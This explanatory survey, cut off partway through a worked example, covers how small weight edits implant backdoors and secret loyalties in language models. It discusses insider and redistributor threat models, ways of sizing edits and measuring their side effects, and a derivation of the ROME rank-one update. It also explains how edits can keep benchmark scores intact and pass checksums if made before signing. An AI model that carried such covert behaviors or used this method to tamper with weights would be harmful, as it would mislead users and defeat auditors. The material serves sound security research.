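# How small a weight change can implant a covert behavior in a large language model

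## Model weights, hidden behavior and who can change a checkpoint before release

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on a fixed design, called the architecture, and a very long list of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and it is slow and expensive. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of those two downloadable models took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train. After training, the weights are data in a file. Anyone who can write to the file can change them without further training, and some changes give the model a new behavior that its users cannot easily detect.

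Changing a very small fraction of a finished model's weights may be enough to implant a covert behavior. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an edit to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, that altered 6,144 of its weights, or 0.0005 percent. The edited model classified favorable reviews as unfavorable whenever the prompt ended with a particular symbol, and its scores on routine benchmarks hardly changed. However, a one-word verdict from a small model is easy to change, and the number of altered weights is only one measure of the size of an edit.

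### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is the saved file or set of files that holds all of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers save many of them during training. The released checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b takes up 60.8 GiB and holds 116.83 billion weights. OpenAI rounds most of them to a coarse format that uses 4.25 bits per weight, so the checkpoint is roughly 520 billion bits.

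A model's weights are large tables of numbers, and nothing in them resembles an instruction. When Microsoft announced a tool that scans open models for hidden behavior, it distinguished these weights from the model's code, where an attacker can plant ordinary malware. Malware scanners look for code, so they don't detect changes to the weights.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), and a series of layers each add to it in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b, it is 2,880 numbers long and passes through 36 layers.

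A layer makes two additions. In slightly adapted notation from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to a token's vector. Because no position receives information from later tokens, only the last position has access to the entire input.

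The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It consists of hidden units, or neurons, and Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, write its output as a sum over them:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, w_n$$

Here $h$ is the incoming vector. Some of a neuron's weights turn $h$ into a number, $a_n(h)$, which measures how active the neuron is. The rest form the vector $w_n$, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activity. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, one of the models that Zeng and colleagues study, has more than 12,000 neurons in its last MLP layer. MLP layers hold most of the weights in many models, including 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion in gpt-oss-120b. Direct edits usually change MLP weights.

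After the last layer $L$, the model turns the vector at the final position into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

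The developers of Gaperon-8B deliberately planted a harmless switch in the model during training. The model continues English text in English, but switches to French if three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow the text. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how the switch works. They ran the model once with the Latin words and once with noise in their place. Then they copied the output of a single component from the Latin run into the noisy run and measured how much of the preference for French this restored.

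Attention in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the nine tokens into the vector at the last position. The signal then stayed in the residual stream through the middle layers, in a form that classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly did not detect. The MLP in the last of the 32 layers converted it into higher scores for French tokens and accounted for about 63 percent of the effect.

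### Backdoors, triggers and behavior that is always on

A covert behavior is one that somebody deliberately puts into a model and wants users and ordinary tests to miss. If it appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or situation, it is called a backdoor, and that word, phrase or situation is the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that he thinks it is Quito. The backdoored model answers Lima, but if a short, odd phrase comes before the same question, it agrees that the capital is Quito. Tests that don't include the phrase find nothing wrong.

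The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the implanted behavior appears. The rate is 98.9 percent for Gaperon's Latin words. This number can mislead on its own. If a backdoor is meant to make a news classifier file every article containing a trigger word under Sports, a broken classifier that files all articles under Sports would score 100 percent.

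Wang, Lu and Li ran a test of this kind in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026). They therefore put the trigger only into articles that were not about sport, and also counted how often other articles without the trigger were classified as Sports. They took the same measurements on the unedited models, which already misclassified between 0.58 and 1.64 percent of the triggered articles.

Despite the definition, triggers also need not be exact. Microsoft found that a fragment of the true trigger often activates a backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. Gaperon, whose trigger is three Latin words, switches to French at least 96 percent of the time under four of the five other word orders, and 69.8 percent of the time when the words are fully reversed. Leakage occurs when the implanted behavior appears on inputs without the exact trigger. Zeng and colleagues test for it on inputs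 with no trigger at all, while Liu and colleagues also test near-copies, such as the trigger symbol typed twice. A model can therefore show no leakage in Zeng and colleagues' test and still misfire on a near-copy.

Some covert behaviors need no trigger. Under the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately oriented it toward advancing a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to users or auditors. The agenda uses "activation breadth" for the range from loyalties that activate only on a password to those active in every conversation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also places backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum.

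A behavior is easier to catch if it is always active. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that evaluators can find a constant political bias by repeatedly asking political questions. This holds for subjects that evaluators think to ask about, but a bias on an obscure subject could be missed because the topic itself acts much like a trigger.

Hidden behavior also differs from plain damage. Banerjee and Aarne call damage sabotage (the model gets worse) and reserve subversion for changes that make the model serve the attacker. Sabotage takes no skill, since overwriting enough weights with random numbers will ruin any model, and the first benchmark run will show it. A covert change has to leave the model's other abilities roughly as they were. Khilar's models answer about 88 percent of ordinary questions correctly, and the owner would notice a backdoor that lowered that figure.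 The change still has to be large enough to install the behavior, but a small one is attractive partly because it leaves less room for damage to everything else.

### Who can write to the file

Wang and colleagues consider a case in which someone with write access alters a model's weights after training but before they reach users. The developer or an outside tester may have already evaluated the model or may still be doing so. The only assumption is that this person has write access. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model does not have it, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that such a person could get it.

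Even a clumsy edit to a checkpoint can go unnoticed for a while if someone makes it after the evaluation, because the tests were run on the unedited weights. An edit made before the evaluation has to get through the tests, which a backdoor will do as long as no tester happens on the trigger.

One defense against late changes is to stop anyone from "swapping out" a deployed model for one with different weights. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Forethought lists this among the security measures it hopes AI companies will take. Banerjee and Aarne propose checksums, short fingerprints computed from the file, together with signatures at each stage of development. A good checksum changes if a single bit changes, so it can detect even a very small edit. But it only shows whether a file matches an earlier one, so if someone edits the weights before the company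 signs them, the company will sign the edited version.

The literature names two kinds of people who might do this.

An insider at the developer could change a checkpoint before release. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders have legitimate credentials, so they don't need to break in as an outsider would. It mentions an intern who, according to a Chinese news source cited by Reuters, sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code and making unauthorized modifications. The details are sparse and the allegation concerns sabotage, so the case is evidence about insiders' access but provides little evidence about hidden behavior. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They worry about senior executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle weights directly and attract less attention.

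The other is a third party who passes on an open-weight model, meaning one whose checkpoint anyone may download. He can download the model, change it and upload the result without breaking into the developer's systems or working there. Zeng and colleagues note that people often run a compressed, further trained or merged copy from a public hub such as Hugging Face rather than the original release. Users of such copies expect the weights to differ from the original, which makes an unwelcome change somewhat harder to notice. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this kind of tampering. It edited the open model GPT-J-6B to produce one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

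A redistributor who alters a model reaches only the people who use that copy, and anyone can compare it with the developer's original, which remains available as a trusted reference checkpoint. An insider's edit reaches every user of the official release. The clean version may then exist only inside the company, perhaps in storage the insider can write to.

### Editing weights and poisoning data

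Most research on backdoors studies a different route, data poisoning, in which the attacker slips examples into a model's training data and the developer's own training run writes the backdoor into the weights. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call control over training data the most common assumption about an attacker's access in the literature they survey. They list three other kinds of access: to the weights, to the distribution of adapters (small add-on weight files), and to a company's fine-tuning interface, where customers upload data and get back a model trained further on it.

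To poison a model, an attacker needs a way to get data into its training, but this doesn't always require inside access. Much of the text for a model's first and largest round of training comes from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot know whether they will survive filtering or have the effect he wants. Later rounds use mostly private data, so poisoning them generally does require inside access.

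Someone who edits a finished checkpoint can test the altered file at once and restore the old one if the edit fails, without the uncertainty of relying on a training run to implant the behavior. A direct edit can also leave nearly all the weights unchanged, whereas training on poisoned data changes almost all of them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on poisoned news articles, 99.84 percent of its weights changed.

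Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless consider direct changes to weights less of a threat than poisoning, because they expect such changes to be easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise. Zeroed weights are visible in the file, and noise sharply raises the model's prediction error, which developers record at every checkpoint. The argument is sound for those examples, both of which damage the model, but an edit that leaves the prediction error unchanged would pass the comparison they describe. They do take seriously the threat of someone replacing the whole model with a separately trained, poisoned one. A small edit is close to such a replacement, except that the new file is almost identical to the old one.

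Published work on small changes to finished weights mainly covers four kinds. A rank-one edit adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to a single weight matrix, which changes how the matrix responds to one direction in its input. A neuron edit rewrites the weights of a few hidden units in an MLP layer, fewer than ten in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. A LoRA adapter is a compact change to weight matrices, learned in a short training run, and anyone who has it can merge it into the weights so that no separate file remains. A bit flip changes one stored bit of a single weight from zero to one or the reverse. Depending on the bit's position, the weight may barely change or may become enormous.

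## How to measure the size of a weight change and its side effects

Liu and colleagues' edit to Llama-3.2-1B altered 6,144 weights, but that count doesn't measure how much each weight changed. Researchers therefore also use other measures of size, and an edit that is tiny by one measure can be large by another. Side effects are hard to measure because a model can keep the same test scores while many of its individual answers change.

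### Six measures of size

Let $W$ be a weight matrix before an edit, $W'$ the matrix after it, and $\Delta = W' - W$ the change. The simplest measure of size is the number of changed scalars, which are the nonzero entries of $\Delta$. Wang and colleagues report both this number and its share of all the model's weights.

Rank describes the pattern of the change. In a rank-one change, $\Delta = uv^\top$, so every row is a multiple of the same row $v^\top$. When the matrix multiplies an input $x$, the edit adds $u(v^\top x)$ to the output, which is always the same vector $u$ scaled by how strongly $x$ points along $v$. Multiplying $\Delta$ by a thousand makes the edit much stronger but leaves its rank at one.

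The relative norm, $\|\Delta\| / \|W\|$, measures the size of the weight change $\Delta$ relative to the original weights $W$. The norm is usually the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A moderate change to one weight barely affects the relative norm when millions of others are unchanged, so it also helps to know the largest change to any one weight, $\max_{ij}|\Delta_{ij}|$.

Trainable parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a LoRA adapter, these are the entries of two thin matrices rather than the model's own weights. The product of the two matrices becomes $\Delta$ when someone merges the adapter. The last measure, flipped bits, is the number of binary digits that differ between the two stored versions.

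### One matrix, measured several ways

In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons per MLP layer, each layer's output matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58,720,256 entries. The MLP layers of most current models are gated, so each neuron has two sets of input weights, which together decide how active it is, and one set of output weights. Each set contains 4,096 numbers and is in a different matrix.

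| Change | Numbers that specify it | Weights it can change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one update | 18,432 | 58,720,256 | 1 |
| Rank-8 adapter, merged | 147,456 | 58,720,256 | up to 8 |
| One gated neuron | 12,288 | 12,288 (4,096 in this matrix) | 1 in each of three matrices |
| One bit flip | the position of one bit | 1 | 1 |

A rank-one update to a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix takes 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers to specify, and a rank-8 adapter takes eight times as many. Either can change every entry in the matrix. Rewriting one neuron takes two thirds as many numbers as the rank-one update and changes only one in every 14,336 entries. Because it alters a single row or column of each matrix it touches, it is also a rank-one change to each of them, so a change can be both rank-one and sparse.

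The table leaves out how far the weights move. If the entries of the matrix are typically about 0.02 in size, a rank-one update with a relative norm of 0.5 percent, spread evenly, moves each entry by about 0.0001. Replacing a neuron's weights with unrelated numbers of the same typical size gives a relative norm of about 1.2 percent in each of the three matrices, and the largest single change is probably around 0.1. The neuron edit therefore changes fewer weights but has a larger relative norm and a larger maximum change.

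Bit flips vary the most in how far they move a weight. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the least significant bit of 0.02 changes the weight by about 0.0001, while flipping a different bit turns it into roughly 7 × 10³⁶, far more than the norm of the whole matrix. Both edits flip one bit, change one scalar and have rank one.

Rounding makes some of these figures inexact. A file can store only certain values, so a change much smaller than the gap between neighboring values may be lost when the matrix is saved. An exactly rank-one update can therefore leave some entries unchanged, making the stored difference only approximately rank one.

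### How published changes rank

Another edit by Liu and colleagues resembles the rank-one case in the table. It changed 22.47 million of the 22.54 million entries in one matrix of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with a relative norm of 0.54 percent. This edit changed more than 3,600 times as many weights as their 6,144-weight edit. Both edits worked on nearly every triggered review, but they were made in different models, so this is not a controlled comparison.

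Ordinary training can produce the reverse pattern, with few changed weights and high rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had effectively changed, but the changes were scattered through nearly all the matrices, and almost every matrix's update was close to full rank. A defender who measured only rank would therefore class these updates among the largest possible, even though they change far fewer weights than a merged adapter does.

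The number of trainable parameters in an adapter does not limit how many of the model's weights differ after merging. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that a standard LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, both small shares of the model's 7 billion weights. But when Wang and colleagues used an adapter to train a much smaller Qwen model on poisoned news articles, 96.66 percent of its weights changed. They warn readers not to confuse the number of trainable parameters with the number of changed weights.

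*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which builds the change to each adapted matrix from fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients that combine them. All the adapted matrices share one list of coefficients, so a dozen or so trained numbers can alter a great many weights. The updates often fit in less than a kilobyte and perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. Using such a small file requires the base model and a way to regenerate the random matrices. The experiments trained models to perform tasks better, so they do not show that a kilobyte is enough for a backdoor.

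### Limiting the change to every weight

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), Garg, Kumar and colleagues asked how far each weight has to move to implant a backdoor. They worked with small text and image classifiers rather than large language models. They took a trained classifier and continued training it to keep its old predictions on ordinary examples and to give one fixed label on examples containing a trigger. Every weight could change, but after each step they pulled back any weight that had moved more than a small set limit, $\epsilon$, from its original value.

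For a small network that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative, they obtained these results. The unedited network was 79.96 percent accurate.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Chosen label on triggered reviews (%) | Accuracy on ordinary reviews (%) | Relative norm of the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.05 | 79.60 | 0.072 |
| 0.005 | 72.08 | 72.76 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 92.48 | 75.77 | 0.54 |
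| 0.1 | 100 | 78.87 | 0.65 |
| no limit | 100 | 79.76 | 0.67 |

The top row shows effectively no backdoor. There are only two labels, and Garg and colleagues counted reviews that already had the chosen label, so a network that ignored the trigger would score about 50 percent. A budget of 0.01, with a relative norm of about half a percent, was enough for a fairly reliable backdoor.

Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 7 points at a budget of 0.005 but recovered as the budget grew. Garg and colleagues suggest that a small budget lets the network learn only the trigger, while a larger one also lets it preserve its old behavior. If so, forcing an edit to be small can increase its side effects. Similarly, Wang and colleagues later found that, among successful edits to one image classifier, the one that changed the fewest weights did the most damage.

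The same budget can also produce different amounts of change. At 0.01, a second type of text network, an LSTM, reached 99.15 percent on triggered movie reviews. Its relative norm was 2.34 percent, more than four times that of the network in the table. Adding up the absolute changes instead of their squares widens the gap to nearly nineteenfold. In both networks, the largest change was about 0.3 percent of the largest weight.

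On small image classifiers, a budget of 0.005 gave success rates between 90.62 and 99.92 percent. The deepest classifier, with 56 layers, lost 1.3 points of accuracy, and the relative norm of its weight change was 5.65 percent. These classifiers choose among ten labels, and Garg and colleagues conjecture that redirecting the other nine classes to the chosen one takes a larger change. They also assumed that the attacker has the model's original training data, but someone tampering with a released checkpoint often lacks it.

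### Measuring side effects on ordinary inputs

Researchers also measure collateral change, which is any change in behavior other than the intended one. One measure is the change in clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. After one of Wang and colleagues' edits to a fine-tuned Qwen model, clean accuracy fell from 94.79 to 94.50 percent, or about 22 fewer correct classifications out of 7,600 news articles.

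The false positive rate is the share of untriggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. In the same Qwen edit, it rose from 0.70 to 0.95 percent, meaning the model misclassified about ten more of the 3,990 articles as Sports.

To measure leakage on near-triggers, Liu and colleagues ran each review with four near-copies of the trigger, recorded how much the error rate rose for positive and negative reviews separately, and took the largest increase. This figure averaged 3.67 percentage points over 18 finished edits, and 6.49 points on reviews from a website that the editor had not worked with. Judged by attack success alone, the first attempts would have looked like decent backdoors even before refinement, because they flipped 67 to 90 percent of triggered positive reviews, but their worst leakage was 25 to 55 points.

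The number of tests also limits what a measured leakage rate of zero can show. If a model produces no leaks on 1,000 independent inputs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that answers a million requests a day would leak about 3,000 times a day.

Benchmark scores cover abilities unrelated to the edit. Across the same 18 edits, the average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores fell by 1.69 points under strict marking and 0.91 under more flexible marking. Missing formatting caused some of the strict loss. In the SmolLM3 edits, the model still gave the right answer to 80 percent of the newly failed problems but left out a formatting marker that strict marking requires.

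### Why accuracy can stay the same while answers change

If an edit turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that this happens routinely when developers compress models by storing their weights less precisely. Across seven benchmarks, compression changed accuracy by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong.

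Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though a changed wrong answer on a four-option test has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Margins tend to be narrower when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often.

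On a general knowledge test, compressing a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with one four-bit method changed 5.0 percent of its correct answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose the model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. About 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If one in three of those 53 becomes right, the model gains about 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points although 83 answers are different. Dutta and colleagues found that changed wrong answers become right somewhat more often than one time in three, which would make the drop in accuracy even smaller.

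A deliberate edit can produce cancellation more directly. Pushing a classifier toward "negative" makes it misjudge more positive reviews, but it also makes it correctly classify some negative reviews it used to get wrong. Reporting the error rate separately for each class reveals this shift. When Liu and colleagues tested their edited Llama models on ordinary reviews from an unfamiliar website, the error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Net accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 predictions changed in each test set of about 4,000 reviews.

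Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same weakness. It is computed from the average log-probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, so higher probabilities on some words offset lower ones on others. Dutta and colleagues therefore separate capability measures, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance measures, which compare the edited model with the original on each item. Measuring a covert edit requires both kinds, because a model can be just as capable as before and still behave differently.

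### KL divergence and the bound on probabilities

The most common distance measure is KL divergence. At one position in a text, let $p(v)$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ the edited model's. Then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This measure is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Researchers usually average it over many positions in ordinary text. Opposite changes cannot cancel in the average because the measure is never negative.

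The unit is not intuitive, but a standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts it into something that is. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{2}}$$

The bound holds for any two distributions when the KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) states that no event's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than this bound. Suppose the original model gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each, and the edited model gives them 60 and 40 percent. The KL divergence is 0.0204, so the bound is √(0.0204/2), or 10.1 percentage points, and the actual difference is 10 points.

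Zeng and colleagues report the average KL divergence on ordinary prompts for two edits to Nemotron-Terminal-8B. Both edits rewrote seven neurons and worked on at least 98.8 percent of triggered tests. The divergence was 0.0180 for the edit fitted with 23 examples and 0.0022 for the one fitted with 2,405. These values imply that, on average, the probability of any next token moved by at most 9.5 percentage points in the first model and 3.3 in the second. The divergences differ eightfold even though the edits changed the same number of neurons, so a neuron count alone is not enough to measure side effects.

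A small average does not guarantee that the most likely token stays the same, as *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out. It also does not guarantee that long outputs and test scores stay the same. An average of 0.002 could come from a slight shift at every position, or from one position in a thousand where the original model was certain of a token and the edited model gives it a probability of only 14 percent.

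Differences also accumulate over a long answer. For text that the original model generates, the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.0022 per token, an answer of 500 tokens reaches 1.1, and the upper bound on the change in any given outcome's probability rises to 74 percentage points. The actual change may be smaller, but a tiny per-token divergence cannot by itself rule out visibly different answers.

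Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the top token changes in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions with a new top token was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. The conversion from KL divergence to this share varied about fourfold with the model and the text. By Felicio's range, an average KL divergence of 0.0022 corresponds to a new top token at 0.6 to 2.7 percent of positions. KL figures from different models or texts are therefore hard to compare, and published work would be easier to interpret if it also reported total variation.

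It is unclear whether these ratios hold for covert edits, because compression changes the weights in a more or less generic direction, whereas someone planting a behavior chooses the direction. KL divergence on ordinary inputs measures only side effects, since those inputs don't contain the trigger. A backdoor that changed the model's behavior only when the trigger was present would score zero.

### Sufficient is not minimal

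An edit that works shows that its size is sufficient, but it is much harder to show that no smaller edit would work. Wang and colleagues asked five language models to write the same backdoor directly into the weights of a small classifier of handwritten digits. All five edits succeeded on every triggered test image and left clean accuracy at 94.99 percent, but they changed 6, 913, 1,052, 1,179 and 8,475 weights. If the study had used only the model that made the largest edit, it would have reported 8,475 changed weights, even though six were enough.

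Even six weights may not be the minimum. The classifier has about 235,000 weights, so there are roughly 6 × 10²⁴ ways to choose five of them, and each choice allows a huge range of new values. Nobody can search them all, so proving that no five-weight edit works would require a mathematical argument about that particular network. Published edit sizes are therefore upper bounds on the smallest edit that works.

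A failure at a small budget does not prove that a working backdoor needs a larger one. Garg and colleagues' movie-review backdoor worked only 72 percent of the time at a budget of 0.005, but their training method may have missed better weights within that budget. The same network reached 96.67 and 97.78 percent at that budget on two other text datasets. The smallest sufficient budget also depends on the success rate required. On the movie reviews, 0.01 was enough for a backdoor that works 90 percent of the time, while 100 percent took a larger budget.

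Each upper bound applies only to the model, trigger and tests used to find it. Wang and colleagues say their six-weight result does not establish that six changes are enough for other triggers or starting models. An edit that passes one test can also fail another. One of Liu and colleagues' edits passed a check on 256 reviews that allowed at most 10 points of leakage on near-triggers, but it leaked 11 points on 4,090 reviews from the same website.

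## Rank-one edits: from changing a fact to implanting a trigger

A rank-one edit that produces a particular behavior needs two vectors, one that picks out the right inputs and one that produces the right output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for finding both, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built it to change single facts, such as the city where a model places the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers then adapted its algebra to implant backdoors, which turned out to be harder than changing facts.

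### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues compared an MLP layer to a memory. A neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights, the vector $w_n$, are the value the layer retrieves when that pattern appears. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the value represents the tokens likely to come next. Researchers still use this picture, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

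Meng and colleagues use the same words slightly differently. Their key $k$ is the whole list of neuron activities at one token, and their store is the layer's output matrix $W$, whose columns are the vectors $w_n$. The value is the product $Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A key therefore involves many neurons, each of which contributes to many keys.

The idea that a matrix can store pairs of vectors dates from work on associative memory in 1972. Suppose the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and let

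$$W = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top + \dots$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_1$ gives exactly $v_1$, because $k_1$ has no overlap with the other keys. Each stored pair is a rank-one matrix, so storing another pair is a rank-one change. But a matrix with 14,336 columns can store at most 14,336 keys at right angles to each other. A language model presumably needs many more associations, so its keys overlap, and changing the value for one key also changes the output for others.

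An experiment called causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to look for facts in MLP layers. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the MLP outputs at the name's last token to their noise-free values, over ten adjacent middle layers, recovered an average of 6.6 percentage points. Restoring the attention outputs at that token recovered at most 1.6 points. Kulumba and colleagues later used a similar test on Gaperon's Latin trigger.

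They concluded that the middle MLP layers detect the subject and add its associated properties to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then carries them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. If this is right, changing what one of the middle MLP layers outputs for a subject's key should change the fact the model recalls.

### Deriving the ROME update

Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ the values it should return for them. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit, meaning that it minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

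$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ has to return a new value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$ and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is a constrained least-squares problem. The standard way to solve it is to introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, which accounts for the constraint. At the minimum,

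$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Now write $C$ for $KK^\top$ and subtract the equation for the original matrix. Most terms cancel:

$$(\hat W - W)\, C = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad \Rightarrow \quad \hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^\top$$

The constraint determines $\Lambda$. Multiplying the last expression by $k_*$ must give $v_*$, so $\Lambda$ is $v_* - W k_*$ divided by the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$. The full update is

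$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the output the editor wants for $k_*$ and the layer's current output. The edit can only add multiples of this vector to the layer's output. If the layer already returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, the edit is zero.

The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines how much of the gap each input receives. Up to a constant factor, $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys (without subtracting their mean), so it records which directions are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ makes the edit respond less to common directions and more to whatever is unusual about $k_*$.

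The denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that the output for $k_*$ changes by the full gap. It also cancels any constant factor in $C$, so an average over a sample of text works as well as a total over all the training data. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles.

The assumption that training made $W$ the best fit is doubtful, since training adjusts all the layers together and never asks one matrix to solve this problem. However, the formula doesn't depend on it. Whatever $W$ is, the ROME update $\Delta$ also minimizes $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the total squared change in the layer's output on ordinary keys, among all changes that turn $Wk_*$ into $v_*$. The smallest possible total is

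$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \frac{\|v_* - W k_*\|^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

An edit therefore changes the layer's output on ordinary text less when the gap is small, or when $k_*$ points in a direction that ordinary keys rarely take. This holds only for the edited layer's output, because later layers can amplify a small change or suppress a large one.

To use the formula, the editor needs $k_*$ and $v_*$. Meng and colleagues get $k_*$ by placing the subject's name after several short random texts and averaging the keys at the last token of the name. To find $v_*$, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the layer's output at that token by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer. A second term penalizes KL divergence on prompts of the form "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the subject as the same kind of thing. The formula then writes the result into the weights in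 one step. The whole edit took about two seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 XL.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the layer has two neurons and a two-number output, and let $W$ and $C$ be the identity matrix. The layer then returns every key unchanged. The editor wants it to return $v_* = (1,1)$ for the key $k_* = (1,0)$.

The gap is $(1,1) - (1,0) = (0,1)$. Because $C$ is the identity, $C^{-1}k_*$ is just $(1,0)$, and the denominator is 1. The edited matrix is

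$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(1,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$ because it is at right angles to $k_*$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6 with $k_*$, so the edit adds 60 percent of the gap to its output, which becomes $(0.6, 1.4)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$.

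Now suppose that the two neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

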